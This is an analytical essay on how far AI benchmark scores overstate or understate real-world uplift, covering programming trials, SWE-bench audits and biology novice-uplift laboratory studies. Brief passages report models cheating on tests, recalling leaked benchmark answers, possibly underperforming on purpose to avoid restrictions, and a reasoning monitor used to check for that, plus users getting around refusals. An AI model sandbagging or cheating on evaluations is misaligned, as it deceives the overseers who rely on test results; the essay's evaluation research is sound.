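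The published case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

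The assessment is awkward evidence about premise 1 because it measures the productivity of Anthropic's researchers by how fast their models' benchmark scores rise, and whether such scores reflect useful ability is the point in dispute. It also compares Anthropic with its own past, so it has no control group. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. METR also said that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations.

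Still, producing better models faster is a much broader outcome than finishing a single task faster, and some informed observers had expected a smaller speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The experts who made forecasts for METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, had overestimated the speedup. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, so people who follow only public releases could reasonably have missed it.

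### Other jobs and the wider economy

Studies outside software found gains even with much older models. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced agents improved most, while the most experienced worked only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

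*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a randomized experiment with management consultants. Consultants using GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. But on one task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without AI.

These results fit the METR trial better than its headline suggests, because the trial studied experienced programmers, and experienced workers gained least in customer support. They also show that small or negative effects were never universal. METR points out that most of the relevant field experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later. Surveys usually find larger gains than experiments do, and newer models may explain part of that difference.

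Hong and colleagues judge that AI's economic impact is growing more slowly than the number of benchmarks on which it has surpassed people. They expect the impact to increase as models do more tasks acceptably well, because staff can only hand over a whole task once a model meets that standard.

### What remains of premise 1

METR's experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025, despite its high benchmark scores, and nothing since has overturned that result. But premise 1 is out of date as a general description of AI in late 2026. Both estimates from METR's second trial lean towards a benefit and probably understate it, and the evidence from Anthropic, despite its flaws, points to a substantial speedup in at least one kind of skilled work.

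Models with the best scores still often can't finish professional work to an acceptable standard. Their users' productivity gains vary widely by task and are probably smaller than the users think. The size of the gap is uncertain and may be changing quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anyone discounting dangerous-capability scores by analogy with office work can therefore no longer assume that the real effect is close to zero. A discount based on the 2025 trial would be too large for current models.

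## Why can a high test score go with little practical effect?

Premise 2 of the argument attributes the gap between scores and effects to differences between tests and real work. Many such differences exist, but they would justify discounting scores in another field, such as biology, only if they distorted scores in the same direction and by a similar amount each time. Some make a model look more useful than it is, and others make it look less useful, sometimes within the same benchmark.

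### Tasks that are easy to test

Test designers need tasks that every model can attempt under the same conditions, with answers a computer can check, so they tend to write out everything the model needs to know. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a coding benchmark announcement from Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, includes an example from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The model has to write a faster version of part of a software library. The instructions list the inputs it must handle, the features it can ignore and what the hidden tests will check, including a speed target of 5,000 times the original.

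Colleagues rarely spell out every requirement. They ask for a bug fix and assume that the programmer will follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and write tests that would catch the bug if it came back. Cognition says models struggle with such unstated requirements. For example, its benchmark checks whether a model fixes a bug everywhere it occurs or only where the user noticed it.

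Training can widen the gap between test scores and practical effect. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts, which is easiest when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Models may therefore improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to test. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Developers also sometimes train for particular benchmarks, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a student specifically for the SAT.

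When METR added tasks that require judgment to its evaluations in November 2026, models did worse on them than on coding. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

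### Passing the tests and passing review

Some of the clearest evidence comes from work graded by both automatic tests and people. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects in the trial of experienced programmers. It passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests, three had poor documentation and three broke formatting rules. Only one had a fault in its core function that the automatic tests had missed.

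In a larger comparison from March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four software maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written solutions. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers had screened for quality. The solutions came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests.

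Maintainers can be inconsistent too. METR also had them review 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted in the past, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore adjusted the models' results:

adjusted acceptance rate = (share of AI solutions accepted) / 0.68

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted rate is 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. About a third of the unadjusted gap therefore had more to do with the maintainers' strictness than with the AI.

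The maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style and others because they broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug. The stylistic faults matter more to some users than to others. METR notes that large, long-lived projects have unusually high standards for documentation and formatting. Someone who needs a script to run once would accept some of the work these maintainers turned down.

Cognition tried to build the maintainers' judgment into its benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and set the criteria for accepting a solution. A model that fails any essential criterion gets zero for the task. When the benchmark came out in October 2026, the best model tested scored 45%. Its scores are probably a better guide to useful work than conventional coding scores, though the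 tasks still come from open-source projects and the models work without human help.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A model may also do well on a test because it has seen the answers. SWE-bench problems come from public software projects, which AI developers also use as training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. On one task, the tests required a parameter that the instructions never mentioned. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

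The same audit found errors that lower scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or instructions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they didn't use a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. Even a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge of the tests might therefore score only about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so further gains could easily have come from better memory of the answers.

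METR found less of this problem. The maintainers in its study reviewed AI solutions that had failed the automatic tests on 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. A solution that fails an unfair test can also still be wrong.

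### The user's time

A benchmark score does not reflect the time people spend writing instructions and checking the results, or the effect of poor prompting, such as the incomplete messages in the medical study.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair one of the 15 AI solutions it reviewed by hand, or 26 minutes if the solution had passed the automatic tests. The original programmers had taken an average of 78 minutes per task. On average, then, a user who spent more than about 36 minutes writing the prompt, waiting, reading the code and working out what was wrong with it would have been faster without AI. The repair times are rough estimates, and METR made them by comparing the AI's work with a finished human solution, which a real user would not have.

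Some kinds of work also take longer to check than others. When Hong and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a graphic in Epoch's style, it produced a cluttered chart that a designer could reject at a glance. It would take much longer to spot a flawed setup in an experiment with a convincing write-up.

### When AI speeds up only part of a job

Suppose AI works perfectly on some parts of a job and makes no difference to the rest. If f is the share of the original time that AI affects and s is how many times faster it makes that share, the new total time is:

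T = (1 − f) + f / s

If AI makes 40% of a job five times faster, the whole job takes 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of the original time. That saves the worker 32%, much less than the fivefold speedup might suggest. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law.

Better performance on the same 40% adds little. If AI made it ten times faster, the total would fall only to 0.64, and if it took no time at all, the total would still be 0.6. Extending AI to 60% of the work at the original fivefold speed would help more, cutting the total to 0.52. Scores on a benchmark that covers only the tasks AI already does well can therefore rise a lot with little effect on the working day.

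The formula also leaves out the time spent using AI. If writing prompts and checking output take 0.1 of the original time, the total rises from 0.68 to 0.78. If they take 0.32, the saving disappears. Faster coding also does not directly shorten the time spent setting priorities and deciding which results to pursue, which OpenAI says its researchers still do.

### When every step has to succeed

The calculation is different for people who might not finish the job at all. If a job has n independent steps and the chance of success at each is p, the chance of finishing is:

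P = pⁿ

With five steps, raising each step's success rate from 50% to 90% raises the whole from about 3% to 59%. But the gains are very uneven:

| Success at each step | Success at all five | Gain from the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | |
| 60% | 8% | 5 points |
| 70% | 17% | 9 points |
| 80% | 33% | 16 points |
| 90% | 59% | 26 points |

Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group, and finishing the task requires succeeding at five steps in a row. If AI raises success at each step from 50% to 60%, about six people finish with AI and two without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If AI instead raises success at each step from 80% to 90%, about 44 people finish with AI and 25 without it. Effects can therefore stay small through several generations of models and then rise fast, even if the models improve steadily at each step.

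The uplift ratio U follows the opposite pattern. It is about 2.5 when step success rises from 50% to 60%, and 1.8 when step success rises from 80% to 90%. So a trial may find almost no extra finishers even when AI more than doubles each person's chance of finishing.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that, on long tasks, AI agents at the time often had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. A benchmark of short questions would mainly test the single-step skills they already had.

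People who do well at one step of a real project often do well at the others, so finishing is more likely than the formula predicts. But one very hard step makes finishing less likely. If AI raises the success rate on four steps to 90% but leaves the fifth at 5%, perhaps because it requires manual skill, only about 3% of people will finish.

Being able to retry failed steps also makes success much more likely. With up to three independent attempts at each step, a 50% success rate per step becomes 87.5%, and the chance of finishing all five steps rises from 3% to 51%. Retrying only helps if people can tell that a step has failed and have enough time and materials to repeat it. AI could therefore help a lot by spotting failures, even if it did not improve anyone's first attempt.

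The experienced programmers in METR's trial could already do every step themselves, so AI mainly affected how long they took, and Amdahl's law describes their gains better. The formula for steps fits novices better, because they may get stuck and never finish. As models improve, each advance may help experts less than the last on the same tasks, and help novices more. A small effect on experts is therefore weak evidence about how much the next model will help novices.

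### How tests can understate what AI can do

One cause is weak elicitation, which means failing to get a model's best work out of it. METR spent only a few hours refining the agent's instructions for its 2025 comparison, and thought that better prompts or more computation might improve the results. It also thought better prompting could fix many of the faults that maintainers found in the 2026 study. If so, some of the gap between automatic scores and human judgment comes from how METR used the models. For example, a reminder to write documentation might make a rejected solution acceptable.

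Missing tools can have a similar effect. In the 2025 comparison, the agent could view, search and edit files and run code, but had no specialized software. Righetti, writing for METR, notes that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A test conducted when the model is released would miss those gains.

Short time limits and single attempts also lower scores. The models in METR's 2026 study submitted each solution once, whereas human programmers can usually revise theirs after a reviewer comments. Another attempt can matter more than a sizable improvement in skill, as the calculation with three attempts shows.

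Models also refuse some questions, and a refusal may earn the same mark as a wrong answer even if the model could have answered correctly. Righetti mentions that safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. Those refusals make the model less useful to an honest scientist, so they should lower the score. But the score would then understate what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

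A model might even deliberately do badly on a test, for instance because it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for this in GPT-5, in which another AI reviewed the model's written reasoning. METR judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, but found many cases of cheating, which tends to raise scores. The check depends on the written reasoning showing what the model is trying to do, and the result applies only to GPT-5.

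Finally, results go out of date. Four new leading models came out while Righetti's team was running its laboratory trial. METR's comparison with maintainers appeared in March 2026, but the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the previous September. Even regularly updated measurements can fall behind, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that some releases may be measured late or never. Such results may be accurate for the models tested but understate what the models available today can do.

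### Is the error systematic?

In METR's 2026 study, automatic scores were higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates in all three projects. A score of 60% on this sort of benchmark therefore probably overstates the share of real tasks a model can finish unaided. But this conclusion applies to models working alone, on their first attempt, under one project's standards. It doesn't follow that the score also overstates how much a model could help a person who has time to experiment.

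The size of the error is much less consistent. Cognition compared models on FrontierCode 2.0 and on version 1.1, which had smaller tasks and looser standards:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

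SWE-2 scored less than five points below Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 of the benchmark, but only about half as much as Opus 5.5 on version 2.0. A discount based on Opus 5.5 would therefore be far too small for SWE-2. SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, so the company has no obvious interest in exaggerating its drop.

The spread is even larger between two versions of Terminal-Bench. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 scores 92.8% on version 2.1, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 89.9%, but only 27.3% on version 4, where Astra scores 57.9%. When a test is easy enough that every strong model scores near the top, it can't show which will do well on harder work. Both comparisons are between tests, so they don't measure real-world effects directly. But if a single discount can't convert scores between two versions of the same benchmark, it is unlikely to convert them into real-world uplift.

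Benchmark points also have no fixed value. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which each extra unit means the same improvement, as each degree does in temperature. METR's time horizon has the same weakness, even though it is measured in human working time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

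The estimates of how long people take are uncertain too. METR averaged the times of people who completed each task and ignored those who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated speed of progress was more stable, as the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

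The gap measured on one generation of models also may not hold for the next. In METR's study, the maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, which suggests that the gap is widening. But the difference was only weakly significant, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. The gap widened in one project, Sphinx, and appeared to narrow in another, scikit-learn, though the second estimate was too noisy to rely on.

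Others see a large and growing gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with company data on real research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios don't isolate the error in any particular test, because some of the difference may come from the extrapolation, which converts a general capability index into task lengths, and some from the messier work inside the companies.

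Even a gap that large would not last long if it stopped growing. Newsroom America reports that METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, making up a 33-fold overstatement would take about five doublings, or around 20 months. Naam argues that real-world horizons are growing more slowly, so the delay could be longer. Premise 2 gives good reason not to take a benchmark score literally, but it does not provide a fixed discount for the next model or for a test in another field.

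## Did AI help novices in a real biology laboratory?

Three biology studies have directly measured how much AI helps novices, one with on-screen tasks and two in laboratories. AI helped a great deal with the on-screen tasks, but its effect in the laboratory was smaller and much harder to measure.

### The scores that raised concern

Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Each of its troubleshooting questions comes with a set of statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and less than 0.1% of the time with ten.

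The test on which o3 outscored 94% of virologists is hard even for specialists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts averaged 22%, although they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up.

The result worried people because novices usually learn to troubleshoot from an experienced colleague, whom such a model might replace. But experts wrote the questions in technical language, and each question already describes the problem clearly. A novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and then judge whether the model's answer makes sense.

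### Novices working on a screen

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some worked with several AI models, among them o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

AI raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after adjustment for differences between people and questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the experts' average. They also did better with AI on six of the other seven benchmarks.

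The study's abstract describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate without it. If p₀ is 5%, the odds of success are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of 0.219 with AI, which is a success rate of 18%, so the uplift ratio U is about 3.5. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so p₁ could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 27%.

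An odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but the two differ more as success becomes common. On one coding task, novices averaged 16.7% without AI and 77.8% with it, a ratio of 4.7. If those scores were success rates, the odds ratio would be 17.5, and reading it as a ratio of success rates would overstate the uplift almost fourfold.

AI made no clear difference on the longest task, in which participants planned a virology project in six parts. The average score was 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI didn't help because they gave all participants the key scientific paper, which AI could otherwise have helped them find. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake. Only about 15 people attempted the task, so the result is weak evidence that AI stops helping when work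 gets longer. Still, this task was the most like a real project, and the large gains from AI came on other tasks.

The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered nearly all the shorter questions. They alternated between working with and without AI, so the questions they answered with AI were not randomly assigned. The difference between their results with and without AI is too large to dismiss for this reason, but a sample of ten people provides little evidence about how uplift varies between novices.

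The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, and they may sometimes have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Users in the medical study similarly dropped correct suggestions from a chatbot.

Malicious uplift also depends on whether the models refuse to help. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants did not mention any trouble getting past the models' safeguards, though some of them may have had it. When the researchers tested four models alone on the long virology task, two refused most or all of the requests. Novices who ran into a refusal could switch to another model.

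### How the Active Site trial worked

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest laboratory trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

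The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were off, so refusals are unlikely to explain the results. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before learning which group they were in.

Participants worked for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. They had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included things they did not need. They could try each task as often as they liked, but could not ask anyone for help or study the subject at home.

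Three of the five tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) made up the core sequence, which models the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. They had announced in advance that the main outcome would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

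Some of these conditions made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials. Others made it harder, since an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings or find a collaborator.

The trial took four people more than a year and, according to METR (2026), cost $1.9 million. The time and expense are one reason so few trials like it exist.

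### The main result

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). U is 0.79, but its confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
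| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the core sequence. Only nine people completed that sequence, so the AI group would have been ahead if one more person had finished with AI and one fewer without it.

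Success was also concentrated in a few people. If success on each of the three core tasks had been independent, about 2% of participants with AI and 1% of those without it would have completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher because people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others. A few unusually able participants in either group could therefore determine which group did better.

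### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. This trial used the usual threshold of 5%. A trial's power is its chance of getting a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size.

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. Only 6.6% completed it without AI, so there were far fewer finishers to compare than planned. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues also expected much higher rates than the trial found.

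If AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the most likely outcome would have been about ten finishers in the AI group and five in the internet group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time, so this result would not have been statistically significant. With five finishers in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for significance, a completion rate of 17%.

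Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. A standard approximation puts the chance of detecting a full doubling of the rate at about 40%, which is slightly too high because the trial used a stricter test than the approximation assumes. A trial of this size would therefore miss a doubling at least six times in ten. Detecting one 80% of the time would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as the trial had.

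The trial is better at ruling out very large effects. It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, and if AI had raised the completion rate to the 40% that the researchers planned for, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The main result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, though we can't infer much from it about whether the models made success somewhat more likely.

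### Signs of a smaller benefit

The evidence that AI helped is clearest for growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

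This evidence is only suggestive. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which made a significant result by chance more likely. Comparing only the people who kept attending can also introduce bias if AI affected who stayed, although 64 people qualified in each group. But success rates, speed and number of attempts all favored the AI group.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. According to the model, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

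If 12% of novices complete a task without AI, an uplift of 1.42 would mean that 17% complete it with AI. The ends of the interval correspond to 9% and 31%. For the whole core sequence, the model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That estimate is higher than the 0.79 in the raw data because the model also uses data from people who completed some of the tasks but not all three.

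The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It also assumes that results on one task help predict results on the others, which is less plausible if AI is good at explaining how to grow cells but bad at designing DNA.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group in which more people start a task will tend to be ahead at every later step, even if AI only helped them get started. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

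Partial progress has no immediate value to an attacker, who needs a finished product. It could still matter if people had more time to complete the remaining steps. The trial ended after eight weeks, so it can't show how many of the people who were ahead would eventually have finished.

### What participants thought of the AI

The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so the weak result was not due to people ignoring the tool. Between the second week and the eighth, they became less confident that AI was helping them. The internet group became more confident that it would have helped, perhaps because they never saw it fail. Both groups most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

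Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells from the models. For assembling DNA, the models had to analyze sequences and recommend the right materials, and they often made mistakes in both. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no better at requesting the right ones. A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore only part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the chat transcripts, also found frequent incorrect advice.

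Designing this kind of work is still hard for AI. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, a benchmark published in October 2026, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required a full laboratory plan. It rarely lacked basic knowledge, but its plans often contained an error that would have stopped the work and that an experienced biologist would routinely check for. A novice might not notice such an error until the experiment failed, and even then might not know why it failed.

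Participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of AI use and success. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that heavier use went with much better odds of success, or with somewhat worse ones. Participants also chose how much to use AI, and those who were struggling may have asked it more questions, which would hide a benefit.

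### A small pilot at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, ran a much smaller study, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

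Three people with AI and one without it completed the procedure on the first attempt. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favor about one time in four. Most of the difference came from the second day, when three of five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of four without it.

After a second attempt, the AI group's total rose to four successes. The paper reports a total of three for the control group, but describes only one success beyond the original one, which makes two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what novices could do without an expert nearby.

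The pilot is more useful for its observations of how AI went wrong. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but some users said that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies will rarely be large enough to measure the size of AI's effect, so they should concentrate on how AI helps or hinders people.

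### Comparison with the programming trial

The Active Site trial and METR's 2025 trial of programmers both disappointed people who had expected large benefits from AI, but the trials had very different participants and addressed different questions.

| | METR's programming trial | Active Site's laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 experts on their own projects | 153 novices |
| Main outcome | Working time per task | Completing three tasks in eight weeks |
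| Without AI | Participants could do the work | 6.6% succeeded |
| Main result with AI | 19% more time (2% to 39%) | 0.79 times the completion rate (0.24 to 2.62) |

METR found a slowdown, but Active Site could not tell whether AI raised or lowered the completion rate, so its result doesn't confirm METR's.

The time taken to grow cells, the only core task that most participants completed, allows the closest comparison with the study of programmers. On average, the AI group took about 33 days and the internet group about 39, with participants who never succeeded counted as taking until the end of the trial. The novices therefore took 15% less time with AI, whereas the expert programmers took 19% more. The measures are not equivalent, because the novices were working on several tasks at once and their times are in calendar days instead of hours of work. But these results don't support the idea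 that AI slows novices down as it did the experts.

The programmers had tacit knowledge that the AI lacked, whereas the novices needed to get such knowledge from the AI, and text could convey only part of it. Unreliable output was a problem in both trials, but the programmers could usually recognize it.

The programmers had overrated AI's help, but the novices lost confidence in it even though it had probably helped them a little. Because the two groups erred differently, there is no simple rule for correcting users' opinions.

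Zhang and colleagues' study is a better comparison for judging whether biology scores overstate uplift, because it used many of the same models as the Active Site trial. AI made novices about 3.5 times as accurate when answering questions on a screen, while the Active Site trial's best estimate of uplift on a typical laboratory task is 1.42 times. The intervals overlap slightly, and answering a question differs from completing an experiment, but the difference suggests that AI helped novices much less in the laboratory than on the screen.

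The trials didn't test how much a real virologist could have helped. Active Site had no third group working with a human expert, so nobody knows whether such a group would have completed the core sequence 10% of the time or 60%. Without that figure, we can't say how much less o3 helped than the expert it had outscored would have.

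## Would newer models or more skilled users gain more?

AI may have helped novices so little in the Active Site trial because laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which text can't teach. If so, better models will make little difference to novices who have had no practice. The other main explanation is that the models available in mid-2025 gave bad advice, in which case the trial's result may already be out of date.

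Active Site's paper on its trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, attributes the low success rates to difficult tasks, a short timetable and participants' lack of laboratory experience. These factors help explain why so few people finished, but they affected both groups, so they don't explain why the group with AI did no better.

### What participants did with the advice

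In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND published a reanalysis of the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a stock, choose a method for joining them, and then do the work by hand. The two choices require no manual skill, so a chatbot should have been most useful for those.

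Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for this task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, so they could count as correct without knowing which pieces to use. Because only 12 people ended up with the right product, the original count made it look as if nearly all the failures had happened during the lab work.

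Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked what each person used in their final attempt. Twenty-seven used a wrong combination, and four more had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked.

| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Counted as choosing correctly | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a correct choice | 21% | 41% |

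The success rate among the 60 is the rate of good choices multiplied by the rate of success at the bench:

12/60 = (29/60) × (12/29) ≈ 0.48 × 0.41 ≈ 0.20

In the original count, 93% of people got through planning and 21% of those succeeded at the bench, which gave the same 20% overall but made planning look easy and bench work very hard. In the recount, each stage stopped more than half of the people who reached it. Hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle, since 17 people with a workable plan failed anyway, but planning was an obstacle too.

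If perfect advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, twice as many as did. If the number of people who completed the whole core sequence had also doubled, from four to eight, the AI group's rate would have been 10.4%, compared with 6.6% for the internet group. That is an uplift of about 1.6, which would probably have been too small to detect in a trial of this size.

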